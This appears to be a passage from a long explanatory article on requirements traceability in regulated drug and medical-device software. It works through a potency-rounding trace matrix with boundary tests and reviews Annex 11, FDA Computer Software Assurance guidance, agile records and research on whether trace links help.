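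The rule is part of the standard. A product that USP covers has to comply with these notices as well as with its own entry, from production until expiry, as USP explains. The rounding therefore belongs in the user requirement. The chain for this requirement could look like this:

- **UR-1, user requirement:** The system accepts a potency result only if, rounded to one decimal place with halves rounded up, it lies within 95.0 to 105.0 percent of the labelled strength.
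- **FS-1, functional specification:** The system calculates potency from the instrument reading and sample weight without rounding any intermediate value, then rounds the final result to one decimal place, with halves rounded up.
- **FS-2, functional specification:** The system compares the rounded result with the stored limits. It accepts a result equal to either limit or between them, and rejects any other result and locks the batch.
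- **D-1, design element:** The rounding function takes the unrounded result as a decimal number. It raises the first decimal place by one if the second is 5 or more, and discards the remaining digits.
- **D-2, design element:** The limit check reads both limits from the table of approved limits and returns "accept" if the rounded result is at least the lower limit and at most the upper one.
- **T-1, boundary test:** The tester supplies four results to the calculation and compares each verdict with the expected one.

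| Input to T-1 (percent) | After rounding | Expected verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 94.94 | 94.9 | Reject |
| 94.95 | 95.0 | Accept |
| 105.04 | 105.0 | Accept |
| 105.05 | 105.1 | Reject |

These inputs expose two likely mistakes. Code that compares the unrounded result with the limits wrongly rejects 94.95 and 105.04. Code that cuts off the second decimal instead of rounding wrongly rejects 94.95 and wrongly accepts 105.05. A tester who used 94.9, 95.0, 105.0 and 105.1 would find neither mistake, because those values need no rounding.

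The last input also exposes an error that a competent programmer could easily make. Python, like most programming languages, normally stores fractions in binary, and the closest binary value to 105.05 is very slightly below it. Python's built-in rounding function therefore returns 105.0, and the system accepts a batch that it should reject. The closest binary value to 94.95 is slightly above it, so the same code is correct at the lower limit. The code would return the correct result for the first three inputs and fail only at 105.05.

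D-1 specifies decimal numbers to avoid this problem. It must also state which way to round a half, because some decimal software rounds halves to the nearest even digit by default, which turns 105.05 into 105.0 again. A later programmer who doesn't know these reasons may replace the function with the shorter built-in one. The University of Maryland's *Tutorial on Traceability* recommends linking designs to their justifications as well as to requirements, and a note on binary fractions beside D-1 would be an easy way to do this.

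### The trace matrix

The trace matrix for this small system has six rows. It includes four further requirements and functions because a trace matrix is most useful when parts of a system depend on each other.

| User requirement | Functional specification | Design element | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| UR-1: Accept potency only within limits | FS-1: Round the final result | D-1: Rounding function | T-1: Boundary test |
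| UR-1: Accept potency only within limits | FS-2: Compare with limits | D-2: Limit check | T-1: Boundary test |
| UR-2: Report moisture to one decimal place | FS-3: Round the moisture result | D-1: Rounding function | T-2: Moisture report test |
| UR-3: Record every change to the limits | FS-4: Store old value, new value, user and time | D-3: Change log | None |
| UR-4: A second person checks the sample weight | None | None | P-1: Weighing procedure |
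| None | None | D-4: Manual override | None |

UR-1 takes up two rows because it needs two functions. D-1 also appears twice, because the potency and moisture calculations share it. These links are many-to-many, so one requirement can lead to several functions and tests, and one function or test can serve several requirements. In a real example from McDowall, three user requirements for a spectrometer that identifies materials arriving at a drug warehouse became eight functional requirements.

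No software implements UR-4. The system cannot detect whether the analyst put the right sample on the balance, so a written procedure requires a second person to check. McDowall calls such requirements "verifiable", as opposed to "testable". The category also includes those that a company meets through calibration, training, a supplier audit or correct hardware installation. The row for UR-4 is complete without a software test. But P-1 proves only that a procedure exists. Somebody has to watch people work or look at the signed weighing records to learn whether they follow the procedure.

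Tracing requirements to procedures early also gets missing instructions to the analysts in time for the final tests. McDowall sorts these requirements by procedure while the project is still under way and uses the list to draft the instructions.

The matrix doesn't show how precisely each link identifies its evidence. McDowall considers links to four levels of detail: the whole of performance qualification, one test script, one procedure within the script, or one step within the procedure. A link to the whole phase is useless when an inspector asks where the laboratory tested a requirement. Links to individual steps are precise but take too much work to maintain by hand. McDowall prefers links to a test procedure, which typically has 10 to 50 steps. A reviewer of UR-1 would then still have to look through those steps to find out whether anyone entered 105.05.

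### What a reviewer can compute

A trace matrix is a list of pairs that a spreadsheet or database can query, most simply to find the requirements that lack evidence. If L is the set of all recorded pairs (r, e), where r is a requirement and e is a piece of evidence, then the unchecked requirements are those that appear in no pair in L. This system has one, UR-3. The programmers have built the change log, but nobody has tested it. Someone could change the lower limit to 90 and the log might record nothing. The company needs a test that changes a limit and checks the log entry.

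The reviewer can also trace backwards from the code. D-4, the manual override, leads to no requirement. Perhaps a programmer added it to get past the limit check during development and forgot to remove it. It lets a supervisor change a rejection to an acceptance, so every test of the limit check could pass while the system still released bad batches. The company has to remove the override, or else justify it with its own requirement, restrict who can use it and test those restrictions. A test that leads to no requirement needs a similar decision, because it may be left over from a deleted function or check something important that nobody wrote down.

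Backward tracing is stricter in aviation. McDowall quotes a rule that every line of code in aircraft software must be "directly traceable to a requirement and a test routine". Drug companies rarely trace individual lines, and many matrices go straight from requirements to tests without listing the code. A reviewer could not find D-4 with such a matrix. Even a matrix with a design column shows only the extra functions that somebody has listed, so the reviewer should compile the list from the code, not the design documents.

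The third use of the matrix is to find which tests to rerun after a change. Suppose the laboratory wants moisture results rounded differently, and a programmer edits D-1. The reviewer follows the links from D-1 back to FS-1 and FS-3, then to UR-1 and UR-2, and from there to T-1 and T-2. Both tests need to be rerun, although the programmer meant to change only the moisture report.

In these regression tests, testers compare new results with old ones, so the company has to keep its earlier test cases and results, as the FDA advised in 2002. When a requirement changes, reviewers trace the links in the other direction. For example, when the FDA tightened the potency limits, a reviewer could have followed UR-1 forward to the limit check and the boundary test, both of which needed new values.

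The retest set is only as accurate as the links. If another calculation also uses D-1 and nobody has recorded that, its test will be missing from the set. If a team instead links every test to every requirement, it will never miss a test, but it will have to rerun all of them after each change.

Keeping the links correct is tedious. McDowall estimates that a typical laboratory system has 250 to 750 requirements, and testers regularly discover that some of them are impossible to test or that nobody understands them. Each correction can affect several documents. Links can also break if a word processor numbers the requirements automatically. When someone inserts a new requirement near the top, every later one gets a new number, but the numbers typed into other documents stay the same. The matrix still looks complete, but most of its links now lead to the wrong requirement. McDowall recommends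 software that manages the documents and links together, at least for larger systems.

### What a link asserts

A link between UR-1 and T-1 records that somebody asserted a relation between them. It does not record that T-1 is a good test.

Suppose the tester had supplied 90, 100 and 110 percent instead of the four boundary values. The system would reject 90, accept 100 and reject 110, as expected. The row in the matrix would still show the same requirement, functions, test number and passing result. But the test would also pass if the code cut off decimals, didn't round at all or used Python's built-in rounding function.

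Measuring how much of the code the tests run would not reveal the weakness either. The three inputs produce every possible outcome of the limit check (too low, acceptable and too high). Engineers call this decision coverage. The FDA considers it a minimum for most software, but insufficient on its own where a failure would be very serious. The agency also warns that a program can be wrong even after testers have exercised all its functions and code.

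The expected results need as much scrutiny as the inputs. The source of an expected result is called a test oracle. For T-1, the oracle is the rounding rule in the US Pharmacopeia, which exists independently of the software. A hurried tester could instead run the program, see that it accepts 105.05 and write "accept" as the expected result. The test would then pass despite the error, and would fail if someone later corrected it. The same thing can happen when a coding agent writes both the function and its test.

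T-1 itself misses at least one fault. Code that stores the result to two decimal places and then rounds it to one would turn 94.949 into 94.95 and then 95.0, and accept the batch. The rule uses only the second decimal, which is 4, so the correct result is 94.9 and the batch fails. None of the four inputs reveals this fault, because none has a third decimal. A reviewer who knows how laboratories store their data might think of adding 94.949, but checking only that the row is complete gives no reason to add it.

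Links are also more useful when they are made early. McDowall calls writing the matrix at the end of a project futile, a document for its own sake. Someone who finds a gap while the testers are still planning can ask them for a new test, but the day before release they will be tempted to link the requirement to an existing test instead.

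## Traceability becomes a rule and is measured (2011 to 2017)

A revised Annex 11 came into operation on 30 June 2011. The European Commission said it revised the annex because companies were using more computerised systems and the systems had become more complex. Under clause 4.4, user requirements should be based on a documented risk assessment and be traceable throughout the life cycle. GAMP had recommended tracing for years, and now the official guidance on EU law called for it too.

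The annex defines the life cycle as all phases from the initial requirements to retirement, including operation and maintenance, so the trace links have to remain after the project ends.

The annex does not mention a trace matrix, although some people in the industry thought that clause 4.4 required one. Companies can therefore choose how to record the traces. For a temperature logger, a column in the requirements document may be enough, while a system with 500 requirements probably needs a database.

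### What an inspector can ask to see

An inspector can check compliance with clause 4.4 by choosing one requirement, such as the potency limit, and asking the company to follow it through the validation file. Under other clauses, the file should contain an up-to-date inventory of the company's systems and their GMP functions. For a critical system, it should also describe the data flows and the connections to other systems. In the laboratory, that description would include the path of a sample weight from the balance to the potency calculation.

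The company should be able to justify its acceptance criteria from the risk assessment. It should show that its test methods were appropriate, particularly for parameter limits, data limits and error handling. If it used automated testing tools, it needs a documented assessment of their adequacy. The file should also report any deviations during validation, such as a test that failed the first time.

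For a commercial product, the company should check the supplier's documentation to confirm that the product meets the user requirements. Inspectors can ask for information about the supplier's quality system and audits. Once the system is in use, they can also ask for change records and periodic evaluations. These evaluations should cover incidents and upgrades and confirm that the system is still in a valid state. The draft revision that PIC/S and the EU published in 2025 makes keeping systems in a valid state one of its opening principles.

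Clause 4.7, on test methods, is in some ways more demanding than clause 4.4. The weak potency test with inputs of 90, 100 and 110 percent would satisfy clause 4.4, but an inspector could object to it under clause 4.7.

### An experiment with 71 participants

Regulators want trace links as evidence. When the revised annex came out, researchers had hardly tested whether the links also help people write better software. Mäder and Egyed (2015), in *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability*, reported a controlled experiment in which 71 participants worked on maintenance tasks from two real software projects, with trace links for only half of the tasks.

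itemis' *Benefits from requirements traceability when maintaining software systems*, a software vendor's account of the study, describes the design in more detail. One project was GanttProject, an open-source program for planning schedules. The other was iTrust, a web application for medical records. Both were written in Java. The researchers chose four tasks from each. For GanttProject they used bug reports exactly as they stood in the project's issue tracker, and for iTrust they took changes from successive versions of the specifications.

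Participants read the code in a prepared tool. When links were available, they appeared in a separate window, and clicking one opened the linked file and highlighted the relevant code. Participants sketched their solutions on paper, so that the results would depend more on whether they understood the problem than on their programming skill. The researchers timed each task and graded the solution as incorrect, partly correct or fully correct. They accepted any solution that worked, even if the project's own developers had solved the problem differently. The participants solved 461 tasks.

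| | Without trace links | With trace links |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 889 seconds | 678 seconds |
| Correct solutions | 50 percent | 74 percent |

The links reduced the average time by 24 percent. The share of correct solutions rose by 24 percentage points, from half to about three quarters, which the researchers reported as 50 percent more correct solutions. Together, these gains raised the number of correct solutions per hour of work from about two to nearly four.

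The participants' comments suggest why. One wrote that the links "prevented me from wasting my time with understanding irrelevant code." Others found some links confusing and wanted a comment explaining each one, or wanted links to the affected lines instead of a whole block of code. All but two said the links had helped them.

These are large effects, and the links probably caused them, because the researchers decided which tasks came with links. It is less clear how widely the effects apply. The participants were working on other people's code, where finding the right place is much of the job. A programmer who has maintained a potency calculation for ten years already knows where it is and would presumably gain less. A sketch on paper also can't show whether the finished change would break something else, which is the main danger when two calculations share a rounding function. There were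 only eight tasks, all short, and neither system was a validated system in a drug company.

The links in the experiment also led to code. Many drug companies' matrices link requirements directly to tests and would have been of little use to these participants, so a company can't assume that the matrix it keeps for inspectors will bring the same benefit.

### Links and defects in open-source projects

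In a follow-up study, Patrick Rempel and Mäder looked for the same effect in real development work. *The benefits of traceability during software implementation* (Mäder, 2015) describes how they examined the components, or separately developed parts, of medium to large open-source projects. For each component, they measured how well the existing links supported a particular development activity.

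For example, a programmer who wants to know which code a changed requirement affects needs links from requirements to code. If a component implements ten requirements and seven have such links, a simple measure would rate its links as 70 percent complete for this activity. The researchers then compared completeness with each component's number of defects and found significantly lower defect rates where the links were more complete.

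Rempel and Mäder published the full study in 2017. It covers 24 projects and four activities, and the completeness of traceability links was significantly related to defects for three of the activities. They used a multi-level Poisson regression, in which the expected number of defects in a component is a baseline multiplied by factors that depend on how complete its links are. The baseline can differ between projects, which reduces the distortion from projects with many defects throughout.

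"Significant" means that chance alone would rarely produce such a pattern, but the links may not be what prevented the defects. Careful teams tend to record their links, and they also review code, write more tests and refuse to rush releases. The organisers of a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German research centre for computer science, observed that safety guidelines prescribe traceability partly as an indirect measure of good practice. If it is a good indirect measure, complete links and low defect rates would occur together even if no developer ever used a link.

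Comparing components within a project helps because they usually share the same tools and rules. But one component may have the most careful developer and another a hurried newcomer. The cause could also run the other way, since developers who keep having to fix an unreliable component may run out of time to record links.

The defect counts may also be unreliable. In open-source projects, the only link between a code change and a bug report or feature request is often the report or request number in the change's description. *Traceability in the Wild* (2018) reports that such links were incomplete in six open-source projects. If a developer fixes a bug without noting its number, researchers may not count the defect against the right component. Poorly linked components would then appear to have fewer defects than they do, which would hide a benefit of tracing.

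The pattern of links can also show how a design divides requirements among components. *Traceability metrics as early predictors of software defects?* (2017) examines requirements that several components implement, and components that each implement several requirements. Defects are plausible in both places, whether or not the links are complete, because one change there can affect many functions.

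Mäder concluded from the two studies together that traceability improves both speed and quality. The experiment supports this for short tasks. The studies do not establish that traceability reduces defects in finished software, although the experiment makes it more likely that links account for part of the difference in defects.

### Ten submissions to the FDA

Unlike the two earlier studies, *Strategic Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects* (Mäder, Jones and colleagues, 2013) studied links that companies had made because a regulator wanted them. It examined the trace information in 10 submissions that manufacturers had prepared for FDA review and found nine widespread problems, which made it harder for reviewers to evaluate the products' safety promptly. It described weak trace information as "casting doubt rather than confidence" on products.

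These were submissions for medical devices, which the FDA reviews before they go on sale. Paul Jones, one of the co-authors, used to review device software at the agency. In *Three steps for traceability in medical device software development quality and compliance* (Jones, 2023), he recalls always looking for enough evidence to justify the manufacturer's claim that a device worked safely and effectively. With good links, a reviewer can start from a hazard, such as an overdose, and find the requirement that should prevent it, the part of the design that implements the requirement and the test that checks it.

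*Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability* (Rempel, 2016) reports that all the manufacturers had tried to follow the FDA's guidance on traceability, but nearly every submission had serious deficiencies. Some lacked whole paths, so a reviewer could not get from one kind of document to another. Others had missing or redundant individual links. Submissions also had problems with the level of detail. Together, these deficiencies made it very difficult to understand why a particular link was there.

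Ten FDA submissions are a small sample, and they may not reflect companies' internal records. A manufacturer with good links in its development tools could have exported them badly. But according to the Dagstuhl seminar organisers, a wider comparison across the automotive, aviation, medical and space industries also found a significant gap between the traceability that guidelines prescribe and what manufacturers deliver.

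Rempel attributes this to teams rarely planning their links and often adding them as an afterthought, too late to help with finished work. Participants in the experiment benefited because they had the links while deciding what to change. Linking the rounding function to the potency requirement six months later doesn't help a developer who has already spent an hour searching for that function.

Links added late are also likely to be worse, because the person adding them has to work out from the finished code which requirement each part serves, perhaps after the programmer has left. If a function seems to belong to no requirement, it is easiest to link it to the nearest one. In the levothyroxine example, that would hide the manual override, which backward tracing is supposed to expose.

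There are still practical reasons to add trace links late. *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues, 2017) reports a discussion of this practice among researchers. A company can assign one or two people to the job without involving the rest of the team, but finding and repairing the missing links takes a lot of effort. These links can help with later changes if they are correct and someone maintains them.

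### What links cost and how they decay

The effort of creating links depends mainly on when people do it. A programmer who has just written a function knows which requirement it serves and can record that in seconds. Somebody who reconstructs the links later has to compare requirements with code, and most possible pairs are unrelated. *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues, 2026) describes three test collections with about 6,700 to 29,600 possible pairs each. In such collections, often only 1 to 5 percent of the pairs are real links.

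At one minute per pair, checking all the pairs by hand would take about 110 to 490 hours. Someone who knows the system could skip most pairs immediately, so the real figure should be lower, and language models can now do part of the search. But one minute is optimistic for a requirement whose implementation is spread over several files.

The links saved participants in the experiment an average of 211 seconds per task, but the participants did not have to create them. If creating and maintaining the links for one function takes an hour, developers would have to use them about 17 times to recover that hour. Many functions in a laboratory system will never change that often. For a drug company, the increase in correct solutions is therefore a better argument for tracing than the time saved, because a wrong change to a release test can do far more harm than the loss of an hour's work.

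The people who create trace links are also not the ones who benefit most from them. The researchers in the 2017 discussion compared trace links with developers' task-tracking tools. A developer who submits a change and closes a task sees the result immediately, but a trace link may not be useful until certification, or until someone else changes the code years later. According to *When Traceability Goes Awry* (2022), a report on researchers' work with a large telecommunications company, links between requirements and tests are needed to measure coverage and ensure that the product meets customers' needs. Those benefits go mainly to testers and customers, so a developer with a deadline has little reason to take care over the links.

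Maintaining the links is harder than creating them, because every addition, change or reorganisation of the code can make some of them wrong. Banerjee and colleagues note that developers often update the links late or not at all, so links in industrial projects are frequently missing, incomplete or outdated. Rempel calls this gradual decay.

The speed of decay depends on how often the software changes and how many links each change affects. Suppose that every change makes 1 percent of the correct links wrong and nobody repairs them. After n changes, the share still correct is 0.99^n, or about 61 percent after 50 changes and 37 percent after 100, although the matrix looks as complete as it did at the start. The real rate could be much higher or lower, but even a small error per change adds up over the ten or more years that a laboratory may keep a system.

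People are not very good at finding wrong links during a periodic review. In *Grand Challenges of Traceability*, Chitre, Hayes and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which software generated a trace matrix and people corrected it by adding and removing links. The researchers had expected people to improve the matrix, but the study showed that they did not. A reviewer's signature on a matrix is therefore weak evidence that its links are correct, especially if the reviewer had only an afternoon to check hundreds of them.

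One way to avoid the work is to stop changing the software. Rempel calls this the "Big Freeze" problem, where assessment and certification cost so much that manufacturers find it difficult to change a product afterwards. Freezing the software keeps its trace links correct but leaves known bugs and security holes unfixed.

### How far the evidence reaches

*The Impact of Traceability on Software Maintenance and Evolution* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 63 studies published between 2000 and May 2020. In 38 of them, the researchers wrote that traceability links make it easier to work out what a change will affect. But in 36 of the 63, the evidence was only a demonstration or a toy example. In ten it came from academic studies, such as controlled experiments, in another ten from studies in industry, and in two from companies that had adopted the technique. Sixty of the papers had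 no co-author from industry, and many presented the researchers' own tracing method, which gave them a reason to show it working.

Tian and colleagues concluded that the field still needed strong evidence from industry. Drawbacks were also easier to find than measured benefits. Twenty-two of the studies mention the effort of creating and maintaining links, and participants in one survey complained that tracing was too expensive for small and medium-sized projects. Many laboratory systems are projects of that size. The experiment, the defect study and the review of submissions all took place outside the pharmaceutical industry, so a drug company has to judge how closely its own systems resemble those studied.

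The best-supported benefit of links is that they help people find the right place in unfamiliar code and understand what to change there. A drug company is most likely to get this benefit when a new programmer or supplier takes over a custom system, if the links reach the code and are still correct. An inspector who follows a requirement through a complete file can't tell whether anyone ever used the links for this. The dates when the links were created would give some indication, because if the company added most of them in the week before release or shortly before an inspection, the programmers wrote the software without those links.

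## Agile methods, less paperwork and Computer Software Assurance (2018 to 2026)

By the late 2010s, many in the industry complained that companies spent most of their validation effort in the wrong places. A test script for a help menu might tell the tester to click "Help", state that a window should open, and ask for a screenshot, initials and a date. A second person then reviewed the page. With hundreds of such steps, a company could fill several binders without testing any function that could harm a patient. If the script contained a typing error, the tester also had to write up a deviation, even though the software had worked. GAMP 5 did not require any of this, and had recommended since 2008 that companies scale the work to the risk. But inspectors were familiar with detailed scripts, and few quality managers expected trouble for documenting too much.

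Another complaint concerned the order of the work. Many software teams had adopted agile methods, in which they build a system in cycles of a few weeks, show each version to users and adjust the requirements for the next. A company that reads the V-model as a timetable approves all the requirements before design begins, so every adjustment means reopening documents and signing them again. According to FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), device manufacturers had asked the agency for clearer expectations and for a "more iterative, agile approach" to validation.

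ISPE and the FDA responded by encouraging companies to produce less documentation. European regulators drafted a revision of Annex 11 that allows agile development but calls for more written evidence than the 2011 version.

### The second edition of GAMP 5

ISPE published the second edition of GAMP 5 in July 2022. ISPE emphasises that the GAMP life cycle is "not inherently linear" and fully supports agile methods, and it encourages companies to keep their records in suitable software tools. The second edition keeps the V-model, which European Pharmaceutical Review's *GAMP 5 update* calls relevant for planning and workflow. The article counts six new appendices and three that ISPE removed.

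One of the removed appendices is D2, which covered functional specifications in the first edition, while D1 covered user requirements. ISPE's table of contents for the second edition lists D2 as retired and has a single requirements appendix, "Specifying Requirements". A company can therefore describe what the laboratory needs and what the software will do in one place.

This suits agile teams, which rarely write two separate documents, but one person writing both in the same record may describe the function and never state the need. An error like the one in the levothyroxine example could then go unnoticed. The supplier's specification had the old potency limits, and somebody could find the error only by comparing the specification with the laboratory's needs. A company that combines the two should still write the need as its own sentence and have someone from the laboratory approve it.

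Traceability is still covered, in an appendix it shares with design review. The new appendices include ones on agile development, software tools and critical thinking. ISPE uses "critical thinking" to mean that people who know the system and the process decide which approach fits the circumstances. For example, they might decide that the help menu needs no test script and spend the time testing the rounding rule. The critical thinking appendix is about 12 pages long, as long as the other two together.

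### A user story with its test and its commit

An agile team can record the same links as the 2008 documents. Suppose a team is building the potency check and keeps its work in an issue tracker, a database that numbers each piece of work.

The team starts with a user story, a short statement of what somebody wants from the system and why. The team then lists the story's acceptance criteria, which are the conditions the software must meet for the story to count as finished. A programmer turns these criteria into an automated test, writes the code and saves the changes as a commit. The version control system stores each commit with its author, the time, a message and a unique identifier.

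| 2008 document | Agile record | Potency check |
|---|---|---|
| User requirement | User story | POT-12: "As a batch reviewer, I want the system to reject potency results outside the limits, so that patients get the right dose" |
| Functional specification | Acceptance criteria | Round the final result to one decimal place, halves up; accept 95.0 to 105.0 percent |
| Design specification | Design note stored with the code | Use decimal numbers, because binary fractions give the wrong answer at 105.05 |
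| Test script | Automated test labelled POT-12 | Inputs 94.94, 94.95, 105.04 and 105.05, with the expected verdicts |
| Test result | Log of the test run | Four passes, with the identifier of the commit |
| Signature | Recorded approval in the tool | Names of the batch reviewer and of the programmer who checked the code |

The number POT-12 appears in the story, the test's label and the commit message. A short program can collect everything with that number and print a row of the trace matrix. It can also list stories without a test and commits without a story. A commit without a story may add a function that nobody asked for, like the manual override.

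In some ways these links are better than those in a spreadsheet. Programmers make them while writing the code, when they still know what each change is for. The links also connect to the code itself, and the log records which version passed the tests. If the running system contains a later commit, the company can see at once that its evidence no longer matches the system.

But a commit shows which files a programmer edited, not which functions depend on them. Suppose the moisture report later uses the rounding function that the team wrote for POT-12. The programmer only has to edit the report, so anyone who searches the rounding function's history will find POT-12 and miss the moisture story. The team can get around this by rerunning all its automated tests after every change. That may take minutes, whereas repeating them by hand might take weeks, which is why the 2008 approach depended so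 much on choosing the right tests to repeat.

A bigger problem is that stories, unlike requirements, describe changes rather than the system itself. After two years, the rule for potency might be spread over three closed stories. POT-12 set the original rule, a later story tightened the limits and another added an exception, so POT-12 is now wrong. An inspector who asks what the system should do today needs one current answer. The team therefore has to keep a list of current requirements and link each story to it, extra work that agile teams outside regulated industries often skip.

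### Computer Software Assurance

The FDA released its draft guidance on Computer Software Assurance (CSA) in September 2022, two months after the new edition of GAMP 5, which already discussed CSA. It issued the final guidance on 24 September 2025 and replaced it on 3 February 2026 with a version that refers to the revised rules for device makers. Those rules, which incorporate the international quality standard ISO 13485, had taken effect the day before.

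The guidance covers software that companies use to produce medical devices or manage their quality, but not the software inside a device or software for making drugs. The FDA consulted its drug centre, and the guidance lists the second edition of GAMP 5 as a further resource, so drug companies have reason to take an interest. But a company that makes only levothyroxine tablets can't cite the guidance as the FDA's policy on its release test, which is still subject to section 211.68 of the drug regulation.

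CSA starts with intended use, which the company should decide separately for each function of a system. The FDA gives the example of a spreadsheet in a curing process, where heat hardens a material. If staff only type in times and temperatures, assessing the supplier and installing the program correctly may be enough. If somebody adds a formula that calculates statistics to monitor the process, the company might have to validate the formula.

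The company then looks for reasonably foreseeable failures, such as a power cut, even if they are unlikely. A function has high process risk if its failure may cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety. The FDA accepts that risk is a spectrum but uses only two classes, high and not high. For a high-risk function, the depth of testing depends on how badly the device could harm someone. For other functions, it depends on the possible damage to production or the quality system.

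Two of the FDA's examples differ only in whether a person checks the software's work. In both, a business system orders materials and delivers them to the production line. In the first, a qualified person inspects the materials before use and should reject any wrong ones, so the risk is not high. In the second, the software also inspects the materials, so the risk is high. GAMP 5's detectability rating leads to a similar result.

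The functions that the FDA typically considers high risk include software that decides whether a product is acceptable with little or no human review. The potency verdict would be high risk by that standard if the rule applied to drugs, because it determines whether the batch passes and a wrong decision could harm patients. This is so even though the FDA lists software that "automate[s] an existing calculation" among the functions that generally are not high risk.

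### Scripted and unscripted tests

In a scripted test, the tester follows recorded test cases. An unscripted test has no prescribed steps, so the tester might work through a realistic scenario with users, guess likely errors from experience, or explore the software and choose each test after seeing the last result.

| Method | Written before the test | Written afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Robust scripted | Objectives, step-by-step cases, expected results | Detailed report, result of each case |
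| Limited scripted | A few step-by-step cases, expected results, a note of any unscripted tests | Summary, result of each case |
| Exploratory | Objectives, each with pass or fail criteria | Summary of the objectives and tests |
| Error guessing | No plan | Summary of the failures the tester tried to cause |
| Scenario | No plan | Summary of the functions tested |

Every record should also state the intended use, the result of the risk analysis, any problems found, who did the testing and when, and whether the software is acceptable. The FDA recommends using system logs and audit trails as evidence instead of screenshots or copies of results the software already stores. Someone reviews and approves the record where appropriate.

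The FDA suggests scripted tests for high-risk functions and unscripted tests for others, but allows exceptions to both. Unscripted testing may find a serious fault that no script covers, and an automated script may be the easiest way to check a trivial function after every change.

Its example record for exploratory testing takes less than a page and describes a spreadsheet for graphing data about products that failed to meet their requirements. The tester created, read, updated and deleted an analysis, and accidentally typed text into a field meant for numbers, which caused an error in that row. The tester would not have found this problem by following a script that said to type "25". The company then restricted the field to numbers, repeated the test and accepted the spreadsheet.

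Unscripted tests are weaker for calculations, because a tester who enters 105.05 and sees "accept" may not know that the result is wrong. For functions like this, a company should write down the expected results before testing, even if the tester also runs unscripted tests. The FDA says it "believes" CSA has benefits, but gives no figures for the time saved or the faults found.

### One system, three levels of testing

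The first worked example in the guidance is a purchased system for managing nonconformances (cases where a product fails to meet its requirements). The manufacturer assesses the supplier's development process, quality system and cybersecurity, then considers each of the system's functions separately.

| Function | Consequence of failure | High process risk? | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a nonconformance record and assign an owner | The workflow may start late | No | Exploratory tests with high-level objectives |
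| Capture electronic signatures | The company may break rules on records | No | Scenario tests with users |
| Ask whether distributed products need a correction or removal | The company may not start a necessary recall | Yes | Detailed script, repeated in various scenarios |

The first function does not have high process risk because staff also separate a faulty product, label it and alert the line manager. If the software fails to open a record, the product should still stay in the building.

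The signature function must record the signer's name and role, and the date and time. A failure would be a compliance problem, but would not foreseeably compromise safety. The manufacturer asks users to sign records in realistic situations and keeps a short account of the results.

The third function prompts the user to decide whether a faulty product that has already left the manufacturer's control needs to be corrected or removed from the market. If the prompt never appears, a dangerous device may stay in use. The manufacturer therefore writes a detailed protocol to test the possible interactions and failures, and records a pass or fail for every case. An authorised person signs the result.

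Under the older habit, the company might have written scripts for all three functions. CSA saves the most work on the first two. How the company divides the functions also matters a great deal. The recall question appears only after somebody has started a nonconformance record. If the system fails to create a record for a product already in hospitals, the question will not appear, and separating and labelling stock in the factory will not help. A careful manufacturer would include creating these records in the detailed script, or treat the two functions as one.

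The FDA does not recommend a trace matrix for every function. It says that more robust scripted tests may need traceability, and it encourages companies to use tracing tools and automated traceability. If a company tests a function, the record links the intended use to the test, though this simple trace may not extend to the design or the code. Some functions have no test to link to. In the FDA's example of a help menu, the manufacturer only assesses the system and its supplier and installs the software. The record contains only the intended use, the risk analysis, a conclusion, and who made the assessment and when.

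### Tools that build and test software

The FDA counts development tools as software that supports production if they test or monitor production software or automate its testing. The company must validate these tools for their intended use, but because they often carry lower risk, the supplier's records and a correct installation may be enough.

The examples complicate this rule. In one, a programmer writes part of a quality system using a debugger, a tool for running code step by step, and then removes everything the debugger added. The FDA says the validation requirement does not apply because the debugger is not part of production or the quality system, but it still recommends a proportionate check that the tool works. In another, a company uses a tool to simulate many users at once and adds the results to its validation file. The FDA recommends the same kind of check and notes that the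 tool does not change the production system's code or data.

A third tool records a tester's clicks and turns them into automated tests. The FDA considers its process risk low because it runs in a separate test environment, where a failure might delay an update but should not foreseeably compromise safety. This reasoning overlooks that the tool could pass a faulty new version, which the company may then install in production. For a high-risk function, a company would do well to put a known fault into the software and confirm that the tool reports it.

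The reasoning about the debugger would be hard to extend to a coding agent because, unlike a debugger, an agent writes code that runs as part of the finished system.

### The draft Annex 11

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), whose inspectors' group was working with PIC/S, set out 33 reasons for a new text in its *Concept Paper on the revision of Annex 11* (2022). The regulators accepted that software teams very often use agile methods and that their records "may not consist of traditional documents", and they wanted to clarify when such records would be acceptable. They also promised to consider the FDA's new draft on CSA.

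They were less flexible about tracing. The paper acknowledged that clause 4.4 of the existing annex did not define traceable user requirements clearly enough, and called for documented traceability between user requirements, any functional specifications and test cases.

The draft Annex 11 followed in July 2025, and Part 11 Solutions' *EU Draft Annex 11* reproduces the text. Under the draft, a company needs approved requirements whether development is "linear or iterative", and has to keep them complete and accurate as the system changes. Closed user stories would not meet this clause without a current list of requirements. The company should link each requirement to its design specifications and test cases, and the draft encourages using tools for this.

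The draft is more traditional about testing and calls for evidence in the form of "executed test scripts, and where relevant, screen dumps". The company should approve the scripts, which should be detailed enough for someone to repeat each step correctly. Risk still determines the scope and extent of the work, with more attention to calculations, product release, boundary values and error handling. The FDA would probably agree with those priorities, but it recommends logs over screenshots and considers a summary enough for many functions.

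### ISPE's objections

ISPE (2025) asked the regulators to state what companies must achieve and leave the methods to industry guidance. It argued that detailed instructions would discourage newer and better practices. ISPE publishes such guidance, so it has an interest in this proposal, but its objections to particular clauses deserve attention.

ISPE objected most directly to the clause requiring approval of test scripts. It said this would rule out unscripted tests, which engineers have used for more than half a century, including on safety-critical systems. It proposed that companies approve the test plans and let competent people write the scripts. The objection is strong for exploratory testing, where the tester can't write the next step until they have seen the last result. ISPE's claim that the clause would also prevent automated testing is less convincing, because an automated test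 is a script that repeats exactly, and a reviewer can approve it in the same tool as the code.

Under the draft, a test counts towards validation only if it traces to a requirement. ISPE replied that many valuable tests look for errors and missing requirements, so they can't trace to a requirement that nobody has written yet. The analyst who discovers that colleagues enter sample weights in the wrong unit may have found a missing requirement. The company could then add it and link the test to it. But a test that looks for missing requirements and finds none would still not count, although it gives some reason for confidence.

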